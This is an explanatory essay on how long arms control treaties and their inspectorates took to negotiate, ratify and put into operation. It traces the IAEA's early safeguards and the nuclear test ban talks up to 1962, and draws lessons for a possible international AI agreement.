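# How long arms control treaties and their inspectorates took to negotiate, ratify and build, and what that suggests for an AI agreement

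## What counts as the time a treaty takes

Arms control treaties bind states to limit, give up or never acquire certain weapons. Many have an inspectorate, which is the trained staff, equipment and procedures an organisation uses to check compliance. The best-known inspectorate belongs to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which monitors civil nuclear material and checks compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. That treaty recognises five nuclear powers and bars every other party from acquiring nuclear weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, has its own inspectorate in The Hague. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which would ban all nuclear explosions, has a worldwide network of sensors but has still not entered into force.

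People who propose an international agreement on advanced AI often use these regimes as a model, especially the IAEA. The time these regimes took matters because governments may not seriously seek an AI agreement until something alarming has happened. They would then still have to write a text, get it through their parliaments and train inspectors. If a worse event came three years after the first alarm and the treaty took five, inspections would begin two years after the event they were meant to prevent.

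Alarm seems to help a treaty start. Bennett (2025) interviewed 21 negotiators and other experts and examined ten arms control treaties for *Evolution of Treaties*, a study for the Secure World Foundation, a research group on space security. He concluded that a successful treaty needs a sense of urgency at the outset, from a horrific use of the weapon or an imminent threat of disaster. He also found that in most cases people had worked for years, sometimes decades, on definitions and verification methods before official talks began. However, Bennett chose the treaties partly for their many ratifications and good compliance, so his sample leans towards successes. It shows that successful treaties usually had long preparation, but not that a treaty without it must fail.

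### The stages, and who acts in them

Pre-negotiation covers the years of proposals, studies and unofficial contacts before governments begin formal talks on a text. Scientists do much of the work, alongside officials and private organisations. Some of it happens in unofficial meetings, often called Track II, where scientists or former officials do not speak for their governments. This stage has no clear beginning because somebody nearly always had the idea earlier, so a historian can usually get a longer count by choosing an earlier starting point.

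Formal negotiation starts when governments send diplomats to agree on a text. The diplomats follow instructions from their capitals and do most of their bargaining in small groups. Bennett strongly emphasizes the role of the chair, who often chooses the members of those groups and assembles the final compromise. Negotiation ends with adoption, when the negotiating states formally fix the wording.

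Next, presidents and ministers decide whether to sign. Signature is a state's formal approval of the text, though people outside the field often mistake it for the final step. According to the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, a signature subject to ratification expresses willingness to continue the treaty-making process but does not establish consent to be bound. In the meantime, it creates one duty, to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A state that has signed a test ban, for example, should not dig a new test shaft, but it does not yet have to accept inspections.

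Ratification is a state's final consent to a treaty, and it usually involves the legislature. The state then deposits a document with the treaty's depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the original text and counts the consents. Once enough states have done this, the treaty enters into force, which means it becomes legally binding on the states that have ratified it.

A working inspectorate may still be some time away, because inspectors need sites to visit and a list of what should be there. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives each party 30 days after the treaty takes effect for it to declare the locations and quantities of its weapons. Inspectors can't check the weapons against the declaration until the party has made it.

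In practice the stages overlap. Governments that expect a treaty to enter into force can set up a preparatory commission, a temporary body that hires staff, writes manuals and buys equipment for the treaty's future organisation. A United Nations handbook on the closing articles of treaties gives the example of the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention, under which the rules drafted by such a commission applied provisionally until the permanent authority could adopt them. States can also apply a treaty's obligations before it enters into force. The 1997 convention against landmines lets a state declare, when it ratifies, that it will observe the central prohibition at once. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Treaties and Agreements* lists SALT II, the 1979 American-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, as never having entered into force, although both sides complied with it until 1986.

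### Why states sign and then do not ratify

The same list gives a rough idea of how long a treaty can take to enter into force after signature. It has dates for 21 nuclear treaties and agreements, excluding amendments and purely political deals. By calendar year, eleven entered into force within two years of signature, three of those in the same year. Five took six years or more, and the slowest, a limit on the size of underground tests, took sixteen. SALT II, START II and the Comprehensive Test Ban never entered into force.

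The most systematic evidence on the causes of such gaps comes from bilateral investment treaties. *Delayed Ratification* (Haftel and Thompson, 2011) followed 2,595 of them from signature to entry into force. Both countries had ratified about half of such treaties within two years, but a quarter of all those signed were still not in force at the end of 2005. Legislative hurdles made a large difference. The statistical model predicted that nearly all treaties would be in force within five years if neither government needed its parliament's approval, but only about half if one of them needed a majority in two chambers. Other actors with the power to block policy, such as courts or regional governments, added further delay.

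Haftel and Thompson found that leaders often misjudge these obstacles to ratification, especially when the partner country's politics are hard to assess, so they may sign treaties they cannot get ratified. American officials told the researchers that a failure to ratify usually came as a surprise.

How far this carries over to arms control is uncertain. Investment treaties closely resemble one another, seldom make the news, and have only two parties each. Haftel and Thompson point out that treaties with many parties, unlike bilateral ones, let a leader sign for the credit with no plan to ratify, expecting another state to be blamed for the delay. They also expect treaties that require more domestic change to meet more resistance, though they did not test this. An arms control treaty that lets foreign inspectors into military sites would presumably require a lot of domestic change.

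Part of the explanation is that different people decide whether to sign a treaty and whether to ratify it. Elsig and Milewicz, in *The Politics of Treaty Signature*, studied 52 multilateral treaties from 1990 to 2005. They argue that diplomats who have spent years on a text and traded concessions over it want to see it signed, and advise their capitals accordingly. Parliaments have no such attachment. For 13 prominent treaties on which the researchers could find delegation lists, each extra delegate made a state 1.5 to 5.3 per cent more likely to sign, with no robust effect on ratification. Delegation size is an imperfect measure of attachment, since a government that already liked a treaty might send more people to the talks. But that would not explain why the effect fades at ratification.

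Their opening example shows how an alarming event can speed up a treaty. The convention against the financing of terrorism had been open for signature since December 1999. In the three months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, its signatories rose from 42 to 131. Many of those countries were slow to ratify, but the text was already finished and the convention needed only 22 ratifications. By April 2002, within seven months of the attacks, it was in force for the states that had ratified it.

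### How many states must ratify first

Each treaty normally sets its own entry-into-force threshold, the rule on how many states, or which states, must ratify before it binds anyone. If a treaty has no such rule, the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) requires every negotiating state to consent. According to the United Nations handbook, no treaty deposited with the UN Secretary-General has ever relied on that default, because universal participation is so hard to get.

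The simplest threshold for a treaty to enter into force is a number of ratifications. A 1956 convention on slavery required two, while the statute of the International Criminal Court required sixty. Other treaties combine a number with particular states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and forty other states. Environmental treaties often get a similar effect by requiring ratification by states that together account for a set share of the problem, so that the largest polluters must be among them. The strictest threshold is a fixed list of states that must all ratify.

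| Treaty | Threshold | Adopted or signed | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties | 35 states | 1969 | 1980 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 named states and 40 others | 1968 | 1970 |
| Montreal Protocol (ozone layer) | 11 parties with two thirds of world consumption of the controlled substances | 1987 | 1989 |
| Kyoto Protocol (climate) | 55 parties, including industrialised states with 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions | 1997 | 2005 |
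| Antarctic Treaty | all 12 negotiating states | 1959 | 1961 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban | 44 named states | 1996 | not in force |

A treaty that needs few ratifications can enter into force quickly, but the first states to ratify may be bound while their rivals are not. This hardly matters for a convention on slavery, since a country loses nothing by abolishing slavery before its neighbour does. But a state that stops testing weapons while its adversary continues may think itself worse off than with no treaty at all, so it will want the treaty to take effect only once the adversary has ratified. Each state whose ratification is required can then block the treaty by not ratifying. The United Nations handbook says that such a requirement brings in the states that matter most from the outset but normally delays entry into force.

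The table suggests that a treaty with an easy threshold for entry into force can still take longer than one with a strict threshold. The Vienna Convention had the easiest kind of threshold and took more than ten years, perhaps because nobody was in a hurry. The Antarctic Treaty required every negotiating state and took less than nineteen months. The Montreal and Kyoto protocols had similar thresholds but very different results. The outcome seems to depend on whether any state whose consent is indispensable is unwilling to give it, and a longer list of such states makes that more likely. The test ban's annex lists 44 states on a technical criterion that didn't consider whether they wanted the treaty. They had taken part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament, the standing negotiating forum in Geneva, and had nuclear power or research reactors.

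Most treaties also add a waiting period of between thirty days and twelve months after the last necessary ratification, so that states can pass the laws they need. The test ban treaty has a waiting period of 180 days, and it also cannot enter into force until two years after it opened for signature. It could not have taken effect before September 1998, even if all 44 states that must ratify it had done so immediately.

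States can sometimes bypass the threshold they set for a treaty's entry into force if it proves too strict. Commodity agreements, such as those on cocoa, require the consent of the main exporters and importers, but governments that are ready often bring them into force provisionally among themselves. As of 2003, five of the six cocoa agreements since 1972 had never definitively entered into force.

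### Who does the checking

The time needed to build an inspectorate depends on who employs the inspectors. Under some treaties the parties inspect each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did at each other's bases under the 1987 treaty that abolished their intermediate-range missiles. Each government chooses and pays its own inspectors, often from its armed forces, and can have them ready quickly.

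An international inspectorate answers to an organisation with many members. It has to recruit across nationalities, agree on a budget and confidentiality rules, and find equipment that every side will accept. But it gives states without capable intelligence services the same protection as the great powers, and findings of cheating come from the organisation rather than from a rival of the accused state. Most of its visits are routine checks of sites that states have declared. Some treaties also allow challenge inspections, which one state can demand of another at short notice if it suspects a violation.

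Both kinds of inspection need the host's cooperation, but a state can also check another's compliance from outside, without that cooperation, using its own satellites, seismometers and other sensors, which are known as national technical means. The American-Soviet agreements of 1972 on missiles and missile defences relied on them entirely, and both entered into force in the year they were signed. Nothing had to be built, because the satellites were already in orbit. However, satellites can count missile silos but can't see what a laboratory is doing indoors, and only a few states own good satellites.

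### One treaty, three answers

How long the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty took depends greatly on the start and end dates chosen. The Conference on Disarmament opened the final talks in January 1994, and the treaty opened for signature two years and eight months later, on 24 September 1996. Measured from April 1954, when the Indian prime minister Jawaharlal Nehru called for a halt to nuclear tests, the treaty took over forty-two years to reach signature. Thirty years after signature, it has not entered into force, so its total by that measure is still unknown.

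All three counts are correct, but they measure different things. The shortest covers only the drafting, once the main powers were prepared to talk. It leaves out the decades of work on telling explosions from earthquakes that the negotiators of 1994 inherited, which weakens it as a comparison for AI negotiations begun just after a disaster, even though it seems the natural one. The longest start-to-signature count includes that work, along with many years in which governments did not want a ban and diplomacy could not have produced one. The open-ended count has more to do with the list of 44 states that must ratify the treaty than with anything about nuclear tests.

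Anyone worried about violations needs to know the lead time, which is the time from a stated starting point to a regime that can detect them. A treaty's legal dates can mislead because they may fall before or after the regime reaches that point. Inspectors could enter plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention only after it bound its parties, but the test ban's sensors have been recording explosions for years even though that treaty is not in force.

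## 1945 to 1968: from the first plans for atomic control to the first IAEA inspectors

International inspection of nuclear plants took about seventeen years to go from proposal to first visit. In June 1945 physicists on the American bomb project called for an international agreement or agency to control the weapon they were building. In 1962 the IAEA made its first safeguards inspection, at a small research reactor in Norway. Safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspection the agency uses to try to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. In between, governments failed to agree on one plan, spent nearly four years turning another into an agency, and then took about five more to allow its first inspection.

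Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* covers these years in detail. Fischer took part in the negotiations and worked for the agency until 1981, so he knew the people and the arguments firsthand. The IAEA published the book for its fortieth anniversary, and he probably shows some loyalty to the agency.

### Inspection first or disarmament first

The Franck Report, written in June 1945 by a committee of physicists chaired by James Franck, asked the American government to demonstrate the bomb to the world before using it on Japan. It warned that the alternative to international control was "an unlimited armaments race". The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had already urged President Roosevelt in July 1944 to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb. Both appeals failed, but counting from Bohr's adds about a year to the time between the first plans and the first inspectors.

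Governments moved quickly after Hiroshima. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada called for the United Nations to take up atomic control, and the Soviet Union agreed in December. The General Assembly created a UN Atomic Energy Commission in its first resolution, on 24 January 1946, less than six months after the bombing.

Around the start of 1946, the US secretary of state appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power authority. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, published that March, proposed an international authority that would own or operate every plant that could make dangerous amounts of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that fuels a bomb. The authority would license and inspect the rest. The report rejected the idea that inspectors could keep watch over nuclear industries otherwise left to national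 governments. Once the authority was working, the United States would stop making bombs and destroy those it had.

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the UN commission. He added that the authority must be able to punish violators and that no great power could veto the punishment. Within a week the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first sign a convention outlawing nuclear weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of its entry into force, and only then work out the controls.

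Whether inspection or American disarmament came first, one side would have been exposed, and better technical work would not have solved this. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its bomb programme while the Americans still had the only bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

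It is also doubtful that either government wanted a deal badly enough. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme within weeks of Hiroshima, and Fischer thinks he would never have accepted the transfer of power that Baruch proposed. About six weeks after Baruch's speech, Congress banned the sharing of even peaceful nuclear technology until effective safeguards existed. Some American officials expected their monopoly to last as long as twenty years, but the first Soviet test ended it after four, in 1949. In June 1947 the Soviet Union did propose a system of reports and inspections, rather like the one that the Non-Proliferation Treaty later applied to other countries, but the Americans and their allies rejected it as too weak. The commission held some 200 sessions before it gave up.

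The Acheson-Lilienthal committee designed an institution in three months but left open much of what inspectors would do, so its report does not show that experts can design a verification system that quickly. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues note in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026) that Baruch's plan also did not spell out how inspections would work, and that the commission debated until 1949 where inspectors could go and what they could measure. The IAEA had to settle those questions later, which took much longer than three months.

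### From a speech to a Statute in 44 months

On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a more limited plan to the General Assembly, in a speech known as "Atoms for Peace". The nuclear powers would give fissile material from their stockpiles to a new international agency, which would distribute it for peaceful uses. Eisenhower hoped that these contributions would slowly shrink the arsenals. He said the plan had the advantage that work could start before countries agreed on a complete system of worldwide inspection.

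The Soviet Union was dismissive at first. Its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, objected that the plan would spread bomb material around the world. The American diplomat Gerard Smith later recalled having to explain to his secretary of state that Molotov was the better informed of the two. When the Soviets asked how the United States would stop the spread, the Americans could only answer that "ways could be found".

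In May 1954 Washington told Moscow that it would create the agency with or without Soviet help. Britain supplied a first draft of the Statute, the agency's founding treaty, that December. Early in 1955 eight countries began to negotiate it: the United States, Britain, France and five producers of uranium. They planned to agree on a text, set up the agency and only then invite others to join. In July 1955 the Soviet Union changed its mind and agreed to take part. Fischer considers this change inconceivable in the last years of Stalin, who had died two years earlier.

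The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil joined the group in February 1956. The twelve countries finished in under two months because they kept the structure that the original eight had drafted. In September the text went to a conference of 82 states in New York. The rules favoured the text, because delegates had eight working days to propose amendments and each amendment needed a two-thirds majority.

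| Step | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenhower's speech to the start of the eight-nation talks | December 1953 to February 1955 | 14 months |
| Eight-nation draft, until its circulation to other states | February to August 1955 | 6 months |
| Wait for the enlarged group to meet | August 1955 to February 1956 | 6 months |
| Twelve-nation talks | February to April 1956 | under 2 months |
| Wait for the conference | April to September 1956 | 5 months |
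| Conference in New York | 20 September to 23 October 1956 | 1 month |
| Approval to entry into force | October 1956 to July 1957 | 9 months |

The whole process took governments just under 44 months, but they spent only about nine of those negotiating the text. They spent far longer finding out who would take part and consulting everyone else.

To enter into force, the Statute needed eighteen ratifications, including those of at least three of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada. When it did so on 29 July 1957, 26 states had ratified, so the last ratification it needed was presumably from one of those five.

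Ratification took only nine months, probably in large part because the obligations were modest. A state that joined the IAEA had to pay its share of the budget, but it had to accept inspections only if it received nuclear help from the agency or asked for them. The Statute is therefore a poor guide to how fast states would ratify a treaty that obliged them all to admit inspectors.

A preparatory commission of eighteen countries started work in October 1956, before the Statute was in force. Its staff worked seven days a week on the budget, the first programme and the choice of headquarters, which allowed the agency to hold its first General Conference, the annual meeting of all members, in October 1957. But the programme dealt with safeguards only briefly. The West, the Soviet Union and several leading developing countries disagreed so widely about safeguards that nobody could forecast what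 inspectors would be needed for.

### The dispute over inspectors' rights

American officials had their own doubts about whether safeguards could work. A task force estimated that a medium-sized chemical plant, presumably one for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel, would need 40 full-time inspectors. Scientists also considered adding radioactive tracers to nuclear material to make it easier to follow, but this proved impractical. One official, John Hall, asked whether the United States should drop Atoms for Peace. He decided against it because he thought less careful suppliers would take over the market.

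In the twelve-nation talks, the United States proposed that the agency approve plant designs, require records and reports, and send inspectors with access "at all times to all places and data". The United States took these rules from the agreements it was already making with countries that bought its reactors.

India led the opposition. Its chief scientist, Homi Bhabha, objected to safeguards on natural uranium, uranium as it comes from the ground, because countries with their own mines would escape them. He also objected to safeguards on every later generation of nuclear material produced from what was originally supplied. A reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium, which can fuel another reactor, so a country that accepted help once might never be free of inspectors. Finally, he attacked a clause that let the agency demand custody of surplus plutonium, which he said would put recipients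 at the mercy of "23 gentlemen in Vienna", the agency's Board of Governors.

These objections had some merit, because the countries that already had the bomb were not offering to be inspected. France, which resented American efforts to keep it from building a bomb, agreed with India about uranium. The Soviet Union also wanted an agency with limited powers.

Most of the American text survived. India won a phrase limiting the agency's rights to those relevant to each project, and the French and Swiss found a compromise on plutonium. Thailand, apparently at American prompting, added a clause letting any state ask the agency to safeguard any of its own nuclear activities. In 1956 the more cynical delegates thought this naive, because they couldn't imagine a government volunteering for inspection. The clause later became a legal basis for the comprehensive safeguards agreements under the Non-Proliferation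 Treaty, so negotiators didn't have to amend the Statute.

### An agency with nothing to inspect

The Statute's drafters had expected safeguards to follow the agency's deliveries of nuclear material, but almost no material passed through it. The United States had pledged 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while the Soviet Union had pledged 50 and Britain 20. Buyers found it simpler to deal directly with suppliers, and Congress preferred to choose the recipients itself. By the end of 1959 the United States had agreements with 42 countries. According to Fischer in *Looking back*, by 1957 none of the four main tasks Eisenhower had in mind for the agency looked likely to be carried out soon.

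The IAEA suffered a worse setback in 1958, when the United States agreed to let EURATOM, the new nuclear community of six Western European countries, apply its own safeguards to American supplies. The IAEA's first Director General, the former American congressman Sterling Cole, protested to Eisenhower. The American member of the Board warned that the agency might as well be considered finished. But the State Department wanted to strengthen Western Europe and tie West Germany into it. It could also point out that EURATOM had a working safeguards system and the IAEA had none. The IAEA thus lost its most important customers partly because of the delay in building an inspectorate.

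The Soviet Union had wanted inspectors in West Germany above all. Once the EURATOM agreement ruled that out, the Soviet Union had little reason to help the IAEA build a safeguards system, and it sided with India in opposing one.

The Board held 25 meetings on whether to recruit the first safeguards staff. In June 1958 it rejected, by 17 votes to 6, an Indian proposal to postpone setting up a safeguards division. A month later Cole appointed a Canadian physicist, Roger Smith, as the division's director and first member.

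Canada and Japan then created a test case for the IAEA, largely to break the deadlock on its Board. Canada in effect donated natural uranium for a Japanese research reactor, and the two governments asked the agency to safeguard it. In January 1959, after several days of argument, the Board approved rules for this one reactor by 16 votes to 2, with 4 abstentions.

The agency needed general rules to avoid days of debate over every small shipment. Its staff produced a draft in May 1959. In an IAEA working group, the British representative complained that the text still left too many questions to be settled case by case. A committee under the Norwegian scientist Gunnar Randers simplified the rules, and the General Conference voted by 43 to 19 to take note of them. The Board approved them on 31 January 1961, 20 months after the first draft. By then 42 months had passed since the Statute entered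 into force, nearly as long as it had taken to create the agency.

### What the first inspectors could do

The rules appeared as the IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards* (1961), usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/26. The system worked in four steps:

- The agency examined a plant's design to check that it served no military purpose and that inspectors could do their work there.
- The operator kept agreed records of the nuclear material and of how the plant was used.
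- The state sent the agency regular reports, and had to notify it within 48 hours of unusual losses.
- Inspectors visited to compare the records with the reports, and measured and sampled the material to see whether the amounts were right.

The system covered only small research facilities and reactors producing less than 100 megawatts of heat. This left out all but small power plants, since a power station turns at best roughly a third of its heat into electricity. The system exempted states with very little material, for example up to ten tonnes of natural uranium or 200 grams of plutonium. States with up to a kilogram of plutonium had to send one routine report a year and received no routine inspections. The system did not cover mines or ore-processing plants. It covered only the first generation of the plutonium and other material that reactors produced, which partly met Bhabha's objection.

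The Board took another five months to agree on rules for inspectors. Under the June 1961 rules, a state could refuse any individual inspector. The agency had to give at least a week's notice of a routine visit, including the inspector's name, the time and place of arrival and the items to be inspected. The state could send its own officials along and choose the inspector's route through the country. Fischer writes that governments were taken aback, even shocked, by the idea of foreigners inspecting their most advanced industries. They feared industrial and military espionage, and were annoyed that the nuclear powers and most of Europe were exempt.

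The first inspection, in 1962, checked the design of a "zero power" reactor in Norway, a type that runs at almost no output and makes hardly any plutonium. That year the agency also agreed to safeguard research reactors in Pakistan, Yugoslavia and the Congo. The United States let it practise on four American reactors, including a power plant at Piqua, Ohio, that was still under construction when the IAEA reported the offer. With the Japanese reactor, the early cases totalled about nine reactors. The United States already had thousands of nuclear weapons, so it had no need to divert material from its four.

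So 1962 is a generous end date for the lead time, because the inspectors of that year could have found very little cheating that mattered. But there was not much for them to miss, because nuclear power had grown more slowly than its enthusiasts predicted and the United States applied its own safeguards to what it sold. An inspectorate for a technology that was spreading quickly could not count on having so little to miss.

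### Why the resistance faded

The next steps met far less opposition. The IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards* (1964) records that the Board extended the system to reactors of any size on 26 February 1964. Fischer dates the decision a year earlier and says nobody voted against it. A year after the extension, the Board approved a complete revision of the system, known as INFCIRC/66, again without dissent. According to Willrich, the Board put the revision into effect after the General Conference took note of it in September 1965, just over eight years after the Statute entered into force.

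The Soviet Union changed its position because its interests changed. France tested a bomb in 1960, and China did in 1964. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Moscow and Washington looked for common ground in arms control and found a shared interest in stopping more countries from getting the bomb. From 1963 their cooperation kept most Cold War quarrels out of the agency's meetings.

India's reasons were probably more commercial. It was buying power reactors from Canada and the United States, and extending the rules to large reactors let the IAEA take over safeguards on them. Fischer suggests this may explain why India did not object, although it had sharply criticised the 1961 rules. Some buyers had wanted the agency involved for years. Japan had asked in 1958 for IAEA inspectors to replace American ones, and the United States had agreed to the change once the agency was ready.

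Neither better inspection methods nor watching the first inspections seems to have persuaded any of these governments. This matters for Baker's proposal, in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), to start AI verification with a limited system that governments can expand once they want to. Baker observes that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems followed a weaker one. The IAEA's early years fit this pattern, and having a staff and a set of rules in place must have made expansion easier. But even the weak system took a long time to establish, and the governments that had resisted it accepted it for reasons of their own.

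The Board extended INFCIRC/66 in 1966 to reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used fuel, and in 1968 to plants that convert nuclear material and make it into fuel. By then the rules covered most of the route to a plutonium bomb, but they applied only to the plants and materials that a state had agreed to put under safeguards, usually because a supplier insisted. A government could admit inspectors to an imported reactor and build another nearby that the inspectors had no right to see.

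## 1955 to 1963: scientists' meetings and the Partial Test Ban Treaty

While the IAEA's Board argued over its first inspectors, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. They began in October 1958 and in July 1963 settled for the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground. The final talks took ten days, and the treaty was in force by October.

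By then scientists from both sides of the Cold War had been meeting for six years, sometimes privately and sometimes as government delegates. If such meetings shorten negotiations, the effect should be visible here, because the main obstacle to a full ban seemed to be scientific.

### From a manifesto to a fishing village

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was much larger than expected and showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive fallout. One of the crew died. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) explains that the accident drew worldwide attention to a danger that officials had played down.

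The British philosopher Bertrand Russell drafted a warning about hydrogen bombs, and Albert Einstein signed it just before he died in April 1955. Russell read out the warning, known as the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, in London on 9 July. Its eleven signatories called on scientists to hold a conference on how to avert nuclear war. One of them, the physicist Joseph Rotblat, had worked on the wartime bomb project and became the chief organiser of the meetings that followed. *The Early Days of Pugwash* (Rotblat, 2001) gives a first-hand account of the meetings, though as a founder Rotblat had reason to judge them favourably.

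The conference took two years to arrange. The organisers planned to meet in New Delhi in December 1956, but Russell cancelled because of the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. They accepted an offer from Cyrus Eaton, a steel magnate, to pay for a meeting at his house in the Canadian fishing village of Pugwash. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met there in July 1957. Rotblat had thought they would probably quarrel and go home, but they agreed to keep meeting, as the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs.

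Participants came as individuals, without instructions, and journalists stayed outside. The physicist Leo Szilard had feared that the Russians would recite their government's positions and force the Americans to do the same. In *Leo Szilard*, he says he learned more from the informal conversations than from the public sessions, because a man could answer with a frown or a smile without saying anything.

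Eaton paid for the first, second and fifth conferences, but he was openly friendly towards the Soviet Union, and the organisers came to think he was damaging their neutrality. According to Sachse, the American members of the organising committee lost patience with him in September 1960, when newspapers quoted him on "his" conference. An Austrian foundation paid most of the costs of two early meetings, and in the 1960s the host country's academy of sciences usually paid.

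Pugwash had no formal route into any government, so its influence depended on who attended. The Soviet Academy of Sciences sent some of its best scientists, and Rotblat says they had influence with Soviet decision-makers. On the American side, Boyd (2022) lists the physicist Hans Bethe among those who helped the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take charge of US participation. Bethe also sat on President Eisenhower's science advisory committee and led a government panel on monitoring a test ban. Someone in his position could easily pass ideas between Pugwash and the government, although this doesn't show that any particular idea was passed on that way.

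### How to tell a bomb from an earthquake

Official meetings of scientists came out of diplomacy rather than the Pugwash conferences. At disarmament talks in London in 1957, the Soviet Union said it would allow monitoring posts on its territory and accepted a British suggestion that technical groups study how to verify a test ban. In April 1958 Eisenhower proposed a meeting of experts. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that a test ban was a political matter, not a scientific one, but agreed in May. The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958.

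*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) reconstructs the technical arguments. The experts agreed fairly easily that instruments could detect explosions in the air from sound waves, radio waves and radioactive debris, and explosions at sea from sound waves in the water. A deeply buried explosion releases no debris, so only seismic waves would reveal it, and earthquakes produce those too. The experts had data from just one contained underground nuclear test, Rainier, which the United States carried out in Nevada in September 1957. Its yield was 1.7 kilotons, equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT, compared with about 15 kilotons for the Hiroshima bomb.

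The scientists' method for telling explosions from earthquakes was called first motion. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the first wave to arrive should lift the ground at every station. In an earthquake the rock slips, pushing in some directions and pulling in others, so the ground should drop first at at least some stations. The method needs several stations that can each pick out that first small movement from the background vibration. Small explosions produce weak waves, so identifying smaller tests requires more stations.

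The delegations proposed very different networks:

- The Soviet delegation wanted 100 to 110 control posts, spaced for hearing explosions in the air. It thought that existing earthquake stations could deal with underground tests.
- Two American physicists calculated that about 650 stations could identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to one kiloton or more.
- The British delegation suggested 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, and ten ships. It expected this network to identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more.

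The conference recommended a system based on the British plan. Even with that system, between 20 (the Soviet estimate) and 100 (the American estimate) earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to visit the sites, and according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, each team would have to search forty to eighty square miles. The experts left the diplomats to settle a dispute over when to inspect. The West wanted every suspicious event inspected, while the Soviet Union wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member.

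The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower proposed that negotiations open on 31 October and offered to stop American testing for a year from that date. The experts' report thus led to formal talks in ten weeks, and all three powers tested bombs in the meantime.

### The agreement comes apart

Data from some of those last tests undermined the experts' agreement. In October 1958 the United States exploded several bombs underground in Nevada as part of the Hardtack II series. In January 1959 the chief American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that the signals were weaker than Rainier had suggested. Ten to fifteen times as many earthquakes might therefore resemble an explosion of a given size. First motion was also harder to read than the experts had thought. The proposed network could reliably identify tests only above about 20 kilotons, rather than five.

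Supporters of a ban then suffered a worse setback. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated that exploding a bomb in a large enough underground cavity might make its signal up to 300 times weaker. This technique became known as decoupling. If it worked, a country could disguise a 300-kiloton explosion as a one-kiloton explosion.

The Soviet Union refused for months to discuss the new data, then sent its scientists to a second official meeting in November 1959. *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, by the historian Kai-Henrik Barth (1998), shows from the verbatim records that the two delegations fitted different lines to data from the same handful of explosions. The Americans fitted *M* = 3.65 + log *Y* and the Soviets fitted *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*, where *M* is seismic magnitude and *Y* is yield in kilotons.

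The two formulas differ by only about a tenth of a magnitude at 20 kilotons, but by more than half a magnitude at one kiloton. The larger gap matters a great deal because small earthquakes are much more common than large ones. The Americans concluded that 25,000 earthquakes a year produced signals at least as strong as a one-kiloton test, while the final Soviet figure was 3,000. Part of the dispute was over readings taken between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosion, where seismic waves arrive weakly. The Soviets left those readings out, and the Americans accused them of distorting the statistics.

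Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality. But he saw no evidence that the American instructions told the scientists to disagree, or that the Soviet scientists did not believe their own arguments. The data were thin enough to support either reading. Bethe, who wanted a test ban, presented the decoupling theory alongside Latter, who opposed one, so the Americans' findings did not simply follow their politics.

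The Soviet optimism about monitoring turned out to be closer to the truth. Carl Romney, a US government seismologist, had told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s, Richards and Zavales write, the actual number was roughly zero. But neither delegation could have shown in 1959 that it was right, because the first-motion method had proved very unreliable and seismologists found its replacement too late for these negotiations.

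To work around the problem, the United States proposed in February 1960 to ban only underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, which it believed corresponded to about 20 kilotons, and to allow about twenty inspections a year in the Soviet Union. In March the Soviet Union accepted the threshold on condition that all three powers also stop smaller tests for the time being, but it did not accept the inspection quota.

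They then argued over how many posts to build first. The American plan put 21 in the Soviet Union, and the Soviet plan put 15 there. The Soviet Union expected the first phase of construction to take about four years and wanted no inspections until that phase was finished, while the West wanted inspections to start after two years. If the governments had signed a comprehensive ban in 1960, the first inspection would therefore have taken place in 1962 at the earliest, and perhaps not until 1964.

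In August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and in October it exploded the largest bomb in history. The talks ended in January 1962 without even a joint statement.

### Sealed stations, and three inspections or seven

Negotiations resumed in March 1962 in a committee of eighteen countries. The Soviet Union now argued that each side could check a ban with its own instruments, and it refused all inspections on its soil.

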